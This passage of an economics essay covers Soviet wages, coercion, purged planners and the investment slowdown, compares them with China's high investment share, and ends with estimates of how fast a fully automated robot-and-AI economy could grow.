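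The cuts could instead have been occasional fits of financial caution. Gregory and Harrison reject this because Stalin was patient and calculating, but a calculating man wouldn't have let the 1936 budget nearly double between July and the final plan. The 1937 cut looks more like a correction after the leaders had gone too far than the result of a steady rule. Nobody measured how effort changed with wages, so Gregory and Harrison also have to infer the shape of the effort curve from what Stalin worried about. There is good evidence that a limit existed and that Stalin knew about it, but much weaker evidence of where it was, and Stalin probably didn't know that himself.

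Stalin also tried to keep consumption down without losing the effort he needed most. Until 1935 the state rationed food, under rules he wrote himself, and gave more to workers in important industries. The principle was "He who does not work on industrialization shall not eat". Rationing encouraged illegal trade, and petitions for better rations overwhelmed officials. One explanation, mentioned by Gregory and Harrison, is that Stalin gave up rationing because the goods weren't reaching the workers he wanted to favour.

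### Force as a substitute for wages

A ruler can pay workers less if fear makes them accept less for the same effort. Suppose fear lowers the consumption needed for each level of effort in the table by 5 units. The ruler then pays 55, still gets 97 units of output, and has a surplus of 42 instead of 37. But police and prison guards also consume, and frightened people put effort into protecting themselves. If the guards consume 3 units and output falls by 3, the surplus is 36, which is less than the 37 the ruler would have had without the threats.

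In June 1940 Stalin's government made it a crime to be absent from work for 20 minutes without permission. Offenders could be sentenced to up to six months' compulsory work at their usual job, with a quarter of their pay deducted. Workers who quit without permission faced two to four months in prison. Between 1940 and 1952, Soviet courts handed down 15 million convictions for absence or quitting. The state had 31 million employees in 1940.

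Even so, most offenders seem to have escaped. Factory managers needed their workers' goodwill, so they hid lateness and absence. Village police sheltered young people who had run home from the factories. In eight industrial ministries in 1947, nearly a third of a million workers deserted their jobs, and the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Yet a bus breakdown could make dozens of conscientious workers late, and therefore criminals. People have less reason to work hard if shirkers usually go unpunished and hard workers sometimes go to prison.

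The labour camps of the Gulag, which held about 2.5 million people when Stalin died, were supposed to be a source of cheap accumulation. But prisoners produced far less than free workers, and by 1950 the camps employed one guard for every ten prisoners. Managers cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas, which left them too weak to work properly. Early release was one of the best incentives, but it took the best workers out of the camps. By the end, the camps were increasingly paying prisoners ordinary wages.

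Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, argue that a camp can be useful to a dictator even if it produces nothing, because fear of it lets the state pay everyone else less. In the simplest version of their model, nobody ever leaves the camp, and the lowest wage that stops people from shirking is:

wage = cost of effort + well-being in the camp + (interest rate × cost of effort ÷ yearly chance of getting caught)

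Suppose effort costs a worker 20 units, life in the camp is worth 10, the interest rate is 10% and shirkers have a 20% chance of getting caught. The state has to pay a wage of 40, made up of 20 for the effort, 10 to match life in the camp and 10 to deter shirking. If it makes the camps so harsh that life there is worth −5, the wage drops to 25. But if managers then cover for their workers and the chance of getting caught falls to 5%, the wage rises to 55, which is higher than before the camps got harsher.

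So the argument depends on catching the right people, and the conviction figures suggest the Soviet state was bad at that. Miller and Smith show how the camps could have held wages down, but not how much they did. They attribute the enormous scale of random imprisonment to Stalin's fear of losing power, not to economics.

Gregory and Harrison conclude that by the early 1950s coercion on this scale was counterproductive. Their best evidence is that Gulag officials thought so too. In the late 1940s the officials proposed releasing all but the most dangerous prisoners, and Stalin refused. Within three months of Stalin's death in March 1953, the security chief Lavrenty Beria had freed 1.5 million people under a five-year-old plan, though he was competing for power and may also have wanted to be popular. Force almost certainly lowered the wage at which Soviet workers would openly rebel, but it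 is doubtful whether it increased the surplus.

### What happened to the planners

Stalin needed accurate figures to know how far he could go, but he frightened the people who were supposed to provide them. In 1929 he purged Gosplan of economists who argued for realistic plans. That year, one planning official remarked that specialists would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. Lewin's *Disappearance of Planning in the Plan* explains how planners made impossible plans add up. If a programme needed 100 roubles and only 90 were available, they could assume that costs would fall by 10% and enter the savings as money they already had.

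Vladimir Groman worked with Bazarov at Gosplan and shared his caution. In a letter to Molotov, Stalin wrote that Groman, the economist Nikolai Kondratieff "and a few other scoundrels must definitely be shot". *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (Gregory, 2004) dates the letter to August 1929, but August 1930 is more likely, because the police arrested both men that summer. In 1931 a court sentenced Groman to ten years after a show trial. He died a prisoner, though accounts differ on the year. Kondratieff spent 1932 to 1938 in a prison at Suzdal, according to the article *Nikolai Kondratieff*. A court then sentenced him to death.

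The date of Bazarov's death is less certain. The biographical record *Bazarov Vladimir Alexandrovich* says that police arrested him in July 1930, that he was sentenced to five years in 1931, and that he was shot in the Siberian city of Barnaul on 29 June 1938. It also gives 1939 as a possible year of death, and other accounts favor that year. The 1938 date is more credible because the entry for the execution names a court, a place and a day.

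Feldman, whose model seemed to support rapid industrialisation, lived longest. He left Gosplan in 1931 and died in 1958, according to the biography *Grigory Feldman*. Some other accounts say he spent many of the years in between in labour camps, so his theory may not have protected him even though it suited the leadership.

After the purge, Gosplan tried to stay out of trouble by doing as little as possible. Stalin kept it because he wanted one agency that would tell him the truth. Ministers had a reason to lie about production because they had to answer for it, while Gosplan's leaders only had to report honestly.

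That was still a dangerous job. Mezhlauk kept his post after proposing the low figure for 1936, but the police arrested him in the purge of 1937. They also arrested Gennady Smirnov, who ran Gosplan for eight months that year. Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran Gosplan in the 1940s, was one of Stalin's favourites until rivals made Stalin distrust him. Stalin then had him shot. Three directors of the state bank were arrested in two years.

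### Ministers who wanted more

Stalin gave the important ministries to men he trusted, and they soon began to lobby him. Sergo Ordzhonikidze hunted down disloyal factory managers as head of the party's control commission, but defended them once he became minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich defended the general interest until he took over transport. He recalled long afterwards that he then "demanded more rails, investment" and quarrelled with Molotov when Gosplan refused.

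These men agreed on the general direction of policy, but each had to answer for his own sector, and more investment made that sector's targets easier to reach. Stalin complained that Ordzhonikidze was making the working class pay for his own failings, and told his colleagues, "It is bad when we begin to deceive each other".

Stalin had encouraged some of this himself in the late 1920s, when he won over regional party leaders by promising them almost unlimited funds. Once the purge had silenced Gosplan's sceptics, those leaders arrived in Moscow with enormous building plans. Political favours also affected who got scarce equipment. Gregory and Harrison describe a study of requests for vehicles from the Politburo's reserve in 1932 and 1933. It found that support from a powerful patron helped a request succeed, while a good economic case made no difference.

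Stalin sometimes resisted the lobbies. From 1933 to 1935 he backed Molotov in keeping investment growth moderate, and he stopped regional leaders from visiting Moscow without permission. Gregory sees him as a ruler who used interest groups when he needed them and tried to limit the harm they did. But the pressure persisted, and in 1947 he was still complaining that the investment plan was badly inflated and that officials wanted to build new factories instead of expanding old ones.

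Regional leaders could also push back on grain, the second of the Politburo's three targets. In October 1931, after a drought, several told a party meeting that they couldn't deliver what Moscow wanted. Stalin and Molotov attacked one of them rudely, then called in all the regional secretaries and gave way. The Lower Volga region, which had a target of 1.97 million tonnes, asked for 1.39 million and got 1.44 million. The Politburo cut Ukraine's target three times the following year, but the cuts were too small to prevent the famine.

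### Orders that stayed on paper

Even when Stalin got the decision he wanted, he couldn't be sure that anyone had carried out his orders. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, describes this problem as a game in which a superior gives an order and the resources to carry it out. The subordinate can obey, take the pay and do nothing, or steal the resources.

Suppose a factory manager earns 10 units a year and would save effort worth 3 by ignoring orders. If the job lasts only one year, the manager ignores them. If it continues indefinitely, and the manager values each year at 90% of the one before, obeying is worth 100 in total. Ignoring orders and being dismissed at the end of the first year is worth only 13, so the threat of dismissal works. But if nobody notices, ignoring orders every year is worth 130. The power to dismiss or even shoot managers is therefore of little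 use to superiors who can't tell which ones have obeyed.

Soviet ministries worked hard to keep Gosplan poorly informed. They submitted plans at the last minute, withheld information on grounds of national security, and proposed modest targets to Gosplan while giving their own factories tougher ones. In April 1933 Gosplan complained that the ministries' plans were too incomplete to use. Some large enterprises near Moscow told Gosplan's inspectors that they hadn't seen an annual plan for years.

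Stalin feared that his directives would "remain completely on paper", so he set several agencies to check on the same people. Checking took time, and his habit of overruling everyone also taught subordinates that it was safest to decide nothing and ask him. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and in 1934 Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in meetings. In September 1933 he protested that the paperwork was piled up to his chest and told his colleagues to decide for themselves, but a few weeks later he scolded them for not distributing tractors as he had said.

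Stalin had complete formal power over investment, but that didn't give him control of the reinvestment rate. Although he could add 3 billion roubles to the budget in a week, he couldn't find out how many factories the money had built.

### Protests over prices and pay

After Stalin died, his successors worried that he had pushed people too far. In June 1953 they told the leaders of East Germany and Hungary to slow down heavy industry. In August Georgy Malenkov, the new head of the government, promised Soviet citizens more food and consumer goods.

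The East German government announced concessions but kept an earlier order that workers must produce 10% more for the same pay. Building workers in East Berlin walked out on 16 June. The government withdrew the order that day, but the next day there were strikes and demonstrations in hundreds of towns. Soviet tanks put them down, and dozens of people died. The government then lowered prices and moved some investment towards consumer goods.

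Leaders who adopt a policy out of fear can drop it once the fear passes, and this shift didn't last everywhere. Malenkov lost his post in 1955, after Nikita Khrushchev attacked him for neglecting heavy industry. Imre Nagy, the Hungarian prime minister who had carried out the change, fell from power soon afterwards.

Polish workers forced their government to change course several times. In June 1956 factory workers in Poznań marched against low pay and high work quotas, and troops killed more than 50 people. By October Poland had a new leader, Władysław Gomułka. Over 1956 and 1957 real wages rose by about a fifth, and the government let peasants leave the collective farms.

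In December 1970 Gomułka raised food prices just before Christmas. Shipyard workers on the Baltic coast went on strike, soldiers and police killed more than 40 people, and Gomułka lost his job. His successor, Edward Gierek, kept the higher prices until February 1971, when he cancelled the increase after textile workers in Łódź, most of them women, went on strike.

The reinvestment rate rose under Gierek despite the protests. Wages grew quickly, but investment grew even faster, and by the mid-1970s it took more than a third of national income. Gierek could raise both because Western banks and governments lent Poland the difference. Its debt in Western currencies grew from about $1 billion to more than $20 billion in ten years. The workers had forced the government to keep consumption above a minimum, and it could do so without cutting investment as long as foreigners were willing to lend.

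When the loans dried up, the Polish government had to choose between cutting consumption and cutting investment. It had tried to raise food prices in 1976 and backed down within a day, after more strikes. Another attempt in July 1980 set off the strikes that created Solidarity, an independent trade union with about 10 million members. One of the Gdańsk strikers' demands was that Poland export food only after supplying its own people. Investment fell by more than two-fifths between 1978 and 1982. The strikes explain only part of that fall, which began in 1979, when Poland was already struggling with its debts. But they did stop the government from making consumers bear most of the adjustment.

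That protection ended when the army imposed martial law in December 1981. Two months later the government roughly tripled food prices, and real wages fell by about a quarter that year. With soldiers on the streets and the union's leaders in prison, the government could raise food prices, which it had failed to do in 1970, 1976 and 1980.

Soviet leaders had a similar experience at home in 1962, when they raised the price of meat by 30% and workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk went on strike. Troops killed more than 20 people. The strike failed, but the government avoided raising the official price of meat again for almost three decades.

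None of these limits protected people who couldn't work. During the famine of 1932–33, the Soviet state deliberately sent food to villagers who were fit enough to work in the fields and denied it to those already hospitalized from hunger. Polish strikers won concessions because the shipyards could not run without them. Managers could hide the true figures because the state depended on them to run its factories. Each limit existed because the ruler needed human work, which a machine economy would not need.

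## Why did investment stay high after it stopped paying?

Soviet leaders feared strikes and slow work, so they avoided squeezing consumption too far, but they still built things that were hardly worth having. Between 1960 and 1985 the Soviet capital stock grew about sixfold while output grew only two and a half times, so output per unit of capital fell by more than half.

Those totals follow from the yearly growth rates (in %) in *Soviet Economic Growth* (Ofer, 1988). Productivity is the growth that increases in capital, labour and farmland don't explain.

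| Years | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

At 1970 prices, fixed investment rose from 14% of output in 1950 to 33% in 1980. At each year's own prices, it levelled off at 27–29% from about 1960, because machines became cheaper relative to other goods. Consumption, including free schooling and medical care, fell from 64% of output in 1950 to 55% in 1980, at least ten points lower than in most countries. Consumption per person still grew quickly for almost three decades after 1950, but by the early 1980s its growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

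Some economists doubted the investment figures because factories could charge more for a slightly altered machine, and statisticians might then count the higher price as extra capital. Allen corrected the figures using one estimate of this hidden inflation and found that the correction made little difference.

### Why the investment share has to keep rising

In Feldman's model, each new machine adds as much output as the last, so a country can grow at a steady rate with a steady reinvestment rate. Once capital has to grow faster than output, a steady reinvestment rate can no longer keep growth steady.

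Suppose the small economy, with 300 units of capital and 100 of output, needs 8% more capital each year to get 4% more output. Output here excludes replacements for worn-out machines.

| Year | Capital | Output | Net investment | Share of output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 76 |
| 10 | 648 | 148 | 52 | 35% | 96 |
| 20 | 1,398 | 219 | 112 | 51% | 107 |
| 30 | 3,019 | 324 | 242 | 74% | 83 |

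Consumption peaks in year 20 and then falls, although output is still growing by 4% a year. By year 38 the economy would have to invest all its output to sustain that growth. A planner can only avoid this by accepting slower growth or getting more out of each machine. Soviet leaders let capital growth slow after 1975, and output growth slowed with it.

### Could machines replace workers?

By the 1970s the Soviet Union no longer had millions of underemployed villagers to staff new factories. New machines increasingly had to replace workers, and *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) argues that they were poor substitutes.

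The measure they use is the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily an economy can use more capital in place of labour. If it is zero, every machine needs its own worker and a machine without one is useless. Here is what happens to output per worker in an economy where capital at first earns a third of income and technology doesn't change:

| Capital per worker | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 0.4 |
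|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 126 | 118 |
| 4 | 159 | 126 |
| 8 | 200 | 129 |

In the first economy every doubling of capital adds 26%. In the second, the third doubling adds less than 3%.

Easterly and Fischer found that Soviet data fitted an elasticity of about 0.4. With that elasticity, productivity grew by a steady 1.1% or 1.2% a year from the 1950s to the 1980s, according to their figures as cited in Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (2006). With an elasticity of 1, the same data imply that productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year to −0.2%. The elasticity assumed therefore determines whether the data point to diminishing returns or to the Soviet Union using its resources less efficiently.

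Then Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found that the original equation mistakenly made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that Beare's correction raises the elasticity to 0.75 and that technical progress then falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. The correction also makes the margins of error much wider. In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but again found a low elasticity with a modified equation. According to Saul, productivity growth also falls steeply in that version.

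According to Simon's summary in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concludes that we can learn almost nothing about the elasticity from the data. That seems right, since Saul's estimates range from 0.37 to 0.69 depending on the source of the output and labour figures.

What the Soviet Union should have done depends on the answer. With an elasticity of 0.4, capital's share of income in the example falls from a third to 6% when capital per worker quadruples. If an economy settled there and kept investing 30% of output, its investment rate would be far above the golden-rule rate, and investing less would raise consumption immediately and permanently. With an elasticity near 1, investing less might have reduced later consumption, and it would have been better to invest in different things.

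Central planning alone probably doesn't produce a low elasticity. According to a literature review on the blog Nintil, a 1985 study by the economist Robert Whitesell found elasticities of about one in Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary. Whitesell suggested that smaller countries might be easier to plan, or that foreign trade forced them to adapt.

High investment alone doesn't explain the slowdown either. Allen points out that Japan raised its investment share from 17% in 1950 to 38% in 1989, while the Soviet share went from 22% to 35%. Japan started poorer but ended up with two and a half times the Soviet Union's GDP per head.

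### Old plants and expensive mines

If a country pours capital into projects that yield nothing, its statistics will look as though capital can't replace labour.

Allen attributes the low Soviet elasticity to two decisions. Planners moved money from building new factories to modernising old ones, even though adding steel capacity at an old works cost 55% more than at a new site. They also developed remote Siberian deposits as the cheap ones ran down, because they wanted the country to be self-sufficient. Between 1975 and 1985 the coal industry increased its capital by 62% and its workforce by a quarter, but produced only 4% more coal. Using less fuel would have been cheaper, but most factories and homes had no meters.

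Popov seems to say the opposite, that planners built too many new plants and neglected the old ones. Soviet industry scrapped 2–3% of its capital a year, against 4–5% in US manufacturing. About 30% of its gross investment replaced retired equipment, compared with 50–60% in the United States. Machines stayed in service for 26 years on average, and repairs cost more than a third as much as all new investment.

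The two accounts can be reconciled. Popov notes that official figures show "reconstruction" taking a growing share of investment in the 1980s, but scrapping hardly increased until 1986. Allen reports that plants that modernised in the early 1970s had 18% more workers afterwards. It looks as though factories used modernisation money to put new machines beside the old ones, then asked for more workers to run both.

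Soviet industry didn't have enough workers to run its machines. Machine-building plants had 63 workers for every 100 machines, and a Gosplan specialist estimated in the late 1980s that a quarter of industrial capital had nobody to operate it. Feldman had wanted existing factories to work more shifts before the state built new ones, but the average number of shifts a day fell from 1.54 in 1960 to 1.35 in 1985.

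### Defence and weak innovation

Military spending rose from about 12% of GDP in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s, according to CIA estimates that Allen cites. If all that increase had gone into investment instead, the investment share would have been 40% rather than 36%. With returns so low, the extra investment would have added little growth. Easterly and Fischer likewise find that defence contributed only modestly to the Soviet economic decline.

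The indirect effect may have been larger. The arms industry took many of the best engineers, and civilian factories got fewer new designs. Allen calculates that if the Cold War caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it explains more than half of the slowdown. That assumption is doubtful, because the fall shrinks or disappears when the elasticity is low.

Soviet managers always had a reason to avoid new methods, since any changeover interrupted production. That was equally true in the fast-growing 1950s, so it can't explain the slowdown by itself. It may have mattered more later, once the country had copied the Western technology that was easiest to copy. In 1970 the Soviet Union and the United States used continuous casting, a cheaper way to shape steel, for about the same share of their steel output. By 1987 the Soviet share had risen fourfold and the American share more than fourteenfold,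 according to figures from the economist János Kornai that Nintil reproduces.

Nobody has shown convincingly how much each cause contributed, but officials knew that some of the new capital was going unused. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10–12% of each year's additional capital stood idle for lack of workers.

### Investment hunger

Kornai, a Hungarian who had seen central planning from the inside, explained in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) why officials kept building anyway. Every manager in a planned economy wants to expand, because a bigger plant brings higher pay, more prestige and more influence with the ministry, and customers are always short of what it makes. Managers in capitalist firms want to grow too, but they have to worry about losing money. Kornai argued that the soft budget constraint removes that worry and leaves "investment hunger", a demand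 for investment that is never satisfied.

Suppose a proposed workshop has a 60% chance of failing. Running a larger plant is worth 3 units to the manager, and losing the job is worth −10. If failure always led to dismissal, the manager's expected value would be 3 − 0.6 × 10 = −3, and the manager wouldn't apply. If the ministry rescues nine failures out of ten, the expected value rises to 3 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.4, so the manager applies even though the project is no better than before.

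A government could announce that it won't rescue anyone, but it has trouble keeping its word. Suppose a ministry approves a plant that will be worth 120 once it opens, after a manager promises to build it for 80. When the 80 is gone, the builders need another 80. The plant was a mistake, since it costs 160 in all. But finishing it now brings in 120 for a further 80, so a sensible official pays. Managers who expect this will promise low costs to get their plants approved.

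Gregory and Harrison's archival research supports this part of Kornai's theory. They trace the soft budget constraint to Stalin's industrialisation drive and say it lasted because he couldn't commit himself to financial discipline. Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that bureaucrats also have a personal reason to prop up failing state firms in the hope that they recover, since closing or selling one means admitting their own failure.

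When everyone applies for funding and nobody fears failure, only the planners at the top can hold investment down. They tended to approve too many projects and then give each too little. Suppose a ministry can spend 100 units a year and each plant costs 100. If it builds one plant at a time, one opens at the end of each year. If it starts ten at once, each gets 10 units a year and none opens until the end of the tenth year. Both methods cost the same and end with ten plants, but by then the plants built one at a time have produced 45 plant-years of output, while those built together have produced none. Around 1980 the Soviet Union's unfinished construction, which counted as investment but produced nothing, was worth more than four-fifths of a year's investment.

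Output targets increased the waste. Many factories had to meet a target for gross output, which included the value of the materials they used. Suppose a pump takes 60 roubles of steel and 40 of other costs, and a new design does the same job with only 40 roubles of steel. A factory that switches to the new design and makes as many pumps as before reports 80 roubles of output per pump instead of 100. Its output appears to fall by 20%, so it keeps the heavier design. The country then needs more steel, ore and coal than it would with the lighter pump, and each shortage becomes a reason to build another mill or mine.

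The same targets made managers reluctant to scrap anything. Replacing a worn-out machine meant stopping production and perhaps missing the year's target, whereas a new workshop might add to the old one's output. Popov describes the result as a vicious circle: planners built capacity to relieve shortages, and the new capacity made the shortage of workers worse.

### Low consumption without anyone wanting it

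This chain can hold down consumption even if everyone in it sincerely favours better food and housing. The manager wants a bigger plant, the ministry wants to meet its target, and the planner wants to end the steel shortage. But steel and builders that go to a half-finished mill aren't available for flats, and no ministry's officials get promoted when families consume more.

The Ninth Five-Year Plan (1971–75) comes close to a test of whether Soviet leaders could shift production toward consumers when they wanted to. Leonid Brezhnev's government announced that consumer goods would grow faster than capital goods and other industrial materials, reversing the usual order. Instead, consumer-goods output grew by 37% and the rest of industry by 46%. The terrible harvests of 1972 and 1975 explain only part of the gap, through their effect on light industry, much of which processes farm products.

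Kornai's theory doesn't entirely excuse Soviet leaders, because they chose the defence budget and showed after 1975 that they could slow investment. Investment hunger explains the constant pressure from below to invest and why the money bought so little, but it doesn't explain the exact share of output that was invested.

Slow growth in consumption also hurt the economy. Ofer argues that when growth faltered, planners cut consumer goods first, which gave people less reason to work hard and slowed growth further.

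### China since 2000

China offers a test of Kornai's theory under different conditions. Most of its firms are private, they compete fiercely, and few of them have output targets. Yet its reinvestment rate has been higher than the Soviet Union's. These are approximate shares of GDP:

| Year | Household consumption | Gross investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 47% | 34% |
| 2010 | 35% | 47% |
| 2024 | 40% | 40% |
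| World average | 56% | 26% |

China's investment paid off for a long time. Popov noted in 2006 that the economy had grown at close to 10% a year for nearly three decades while its investment share climbed. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in the same year that capital still earned a return of about 20%.

Returns have fallen since. In 2007 China invested about 41% of GDP and grew by 14%, so it invested roughly 3 units for each extra unit of yearly output. By 2024 it was investing 8. This comparison exaggerates the decline, because a country with more capital has more to replace. But World Bank economists found that productivity growth also fell, from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after.

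Local officials have had incentives similar to those of Kornai's managers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012, finding that promotion depended on connections rather than growth, at least for rank within the Communist Party. Even if growth counts for only some posts, officials have a reason to build, because a new motorway raises GDP while they are in office and the loan falls due after they leave.

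State banks supplied much of the money, often to companies that local governments had set up to borrow on their behalf. The lenders expected a rescue if the companies couldn't repay, and they were largely right. At the end of 2022, a road and bridge company in Zunyi, in the poor province of Guizhou, got 20 more years to repay loans of 15.6 billion yuan, with no principal due for the first ten. In November 2024, the central government let local governments replace up to 10 trillion yuan of such hidden debts with official bonds.

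Households helped pay for this investment through their savings accounts. Until 2015 the central bank capped deposit rates, which kept loans cheap. In 2011 a one-year deposit paid 3.5% while prices rose by 5.4%, so savers' deposits lost about 2% of their purchasing power. Malhar Nabar of the International Monetary Fund found that urban households saved more when real deposit rates fell, probably because they were saving towards a fixed sum for a flat, school fees or old age.

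Households' need to save matters as much as the banks do. Many Chinese people have small pensions and limited health insurance, and migrants often can't use public services in the cities where they work. Households also receive a smaller share of national income than in most countries. So investment hunger explains much about where the money went, but household consumption might have been a small share of GDP even without it.

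### Is Chinese consumption really so low?

The economists Jun Zhang and Tian Zhu argue that China's official figures leave out much of what people consume. Chinese statisticians have valued owner-occupied housing largely by its construction cost, which gives a figure far below what it would rent for in Shanghai. Some people charge private cars and dinners to company accounts, and rich families tend not to answer surveys.

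Suppose official household consumption is 40 out of a GDP of 100. If the true rental value of homes is 6 units higher than the official figure, consumption becomes 46 out of 106, or 43%. If another 4 units recorded as business spending are really private consumption, the share reaches 47%. Even these generous corrections leave China well below the world average.

A better defence of the Chinese record is that consumption can grow fast even when its share of output is low. Chinese consumption per person roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2019, and few countries that consumed a larger share of their output came close to that. China still has much less capital per worker than rich countries, so it hasn't obviously run out of useful things to build. And a railway can be worth more to a region than it earns from tickets, so low financial returns are an imperfect guide to an investment's value.

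Those arguments are stronger for 2005 than for today. Empty flats and loans that borrowers can't repay suggest that much recent investment went to the wrong places, even if the country as a whole could use more capital. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to go into artificial intelligence, computing power and electric vehicles.

### The plan for 2026–2030

In October 2025 the Communist Party adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 plan that call for household consumption to take a clearly larger share of GDP but give no figure. The proposals also put a modern industrial system first among their tasks and call for manufacturing to keep a reasonable share of the economy. The two aims can conflict, and it is easier to tell whether an official has built a battery plant than whether families feel secure enough to spend.

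Government spending on the shift has been modest. In 2025 the government spent 300 billion yuan, about 0.2% of GDP, on subsidies for people who traded in old cars and appliances. It raised the minimum pension for people outside the main workplace scheme by 20 yuan a month, or roughly $3. Appliance subsidies may also bring forward purchases people would have made later.

The plan's first annual accounts won't appear until early 2027, but figures for 2025, the year before it began, show how difficult the change is. Fixed-asset investment fell by 3.8%, the first yearly drop in decades, mainly because property building collapsed. Household spending per person rose by 4.4%, while the economy grew by 5%. Foreign buyers took much of the difference, and the trade surplus in goods reached almost $1.2 trillion.

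A trading country can export the output it doesn't invest, and it will if its own households lack the income or the confidence to buy it. Cutting wasteful investment therefore doesn't raise consumption by itself. Households also have to receive more money, through wages, pensions or a share of what the capital earns.

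## How much reinvestment could a machine economy use?

The Soviet Union ended up with more machines than its workers could run. An economy that could build its own workers wouldn't have this problem, so it could productively reinvest a much larger share of its output. Its growth would depend on how quickly its machines could make more machines.

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together if all output is reinvested. In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it from a list of what each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product.

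### Steel and machines

Take an economy that makes only steel and machines, and uses up both within a year:

| To make | Steel needed | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of steel | 0.4 tonnes | 0.1 |
| 1 machine | 0.8 tonnes | 0.6 |

If the economy starts the year with 160 tonnes of steel and 80 machines, it can make 200 tonnes of steel and 100 machines. Steelmaking takes 80 tonnes and 20 machines, and machine-making takes the other 80 tonnes and 60 machines. Both stocks grow by 25%, and they can grow by 25% again the next year.

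The economy could make 112 machines instead, an increase of 40%. But that would leave only enough machines to make 128 tonnes of steel, and the steel shortage would limit growth the following year. The fastest growth both industries can sustain is 25%. If people took half of each year's gain for themselves, the economy would grow by 12.5%.

### Estimates for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the rate for a real economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official US tables of what each of 398 sectors bought from the others in 2017, along with statistics on how much capital each sector used and how fast it wore out. He assumes that robots and AI replace all the workers and, at first, that nothing else about production changes.

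The machines that would replace human workers are cheap. Binder puts a robot body at $30,000. A robot that works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. All the machine workers, including the robots, also need computing. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. It replaces about 130 human workers if a widely used estimate of the brain's computing power is right. If each of those workers costs $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in under three weeks.

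Here is how the growth rate changes as Binder adds costs and delays:

| Costs included | Factories keep today's hours | Factories staffed day and night | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which would double it every nine to 14 months. At today's factory hours, doubling would take about a year and a half, so a good part of the speed comes from running the same machines for more hours.

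Construction delays lower the rate because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Binder allows an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If buildings took two years and equipment six months, the rate with factories staffed day and night would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, even without counting the extra mining costs.

The cost of robots and computing matters more than Binder (2026) suggests in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. In the original study, a tenfold increase in this cost cuts the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, though Binder says that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. Costs could be that high, since plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

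### Energy, chips and the last few tasks

Oil would run short first. Building the capital for an economy four times the size of today's would use most of the remaining reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

Binder assumes the doubled cost of mining also covers a switch away from fossil fuels. That looks too optimistic, because other figures in the same study show a larger slowdown. Before construction delays, the rate drops from the table's 0.70 to 0.50 if the economy runs on nuclear power, and to 0.45 if it runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't last the night.

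This is because a power system takes a long time to reproduce itself. With today's solar panels, the electricity sector needs 1.57 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The sector therefore can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.57, or 0.64 a year, and neither can anything that depends on it. Binder thinks that lightweight panels built to last a single year could eventually let the power system double in a few weeks, but they depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

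Chips are harder to judge. Data centres take up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even expensive chips would use few resources. But a small industry can still be slow to expand. Advanced chip factories need equipment that very few firms can make, and the official tables don't separate the most advanced chips from simpler ones. If the supply of suitable chips doubled only every three years, a shortage could limit the number of AI workers however much steel the economy produced. Binder accepts that robots and chips could be tighter limits than energy.

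All these rates also assume that machines can do every job in production. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that an economy's total output is limited by the tasks it does worst. In their model, productivity growth drops sharply if people stop automating new tasks, even though machines keep getting better at the ones already automated.

Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That assumes the freed workers can do the remaining task. An economy that doubles every 14 months would reach that limit in about five years, unless someone had automated the last task by then. If humans still did one task in five, it would reach the limit in under three years.

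The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that fully automating production would greatly increase growth, even if AI did no research. The dispute is mostly about whether full automation will happen. Grilo rightly points out in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to show how likely it is.

### Old methods and disposable machines

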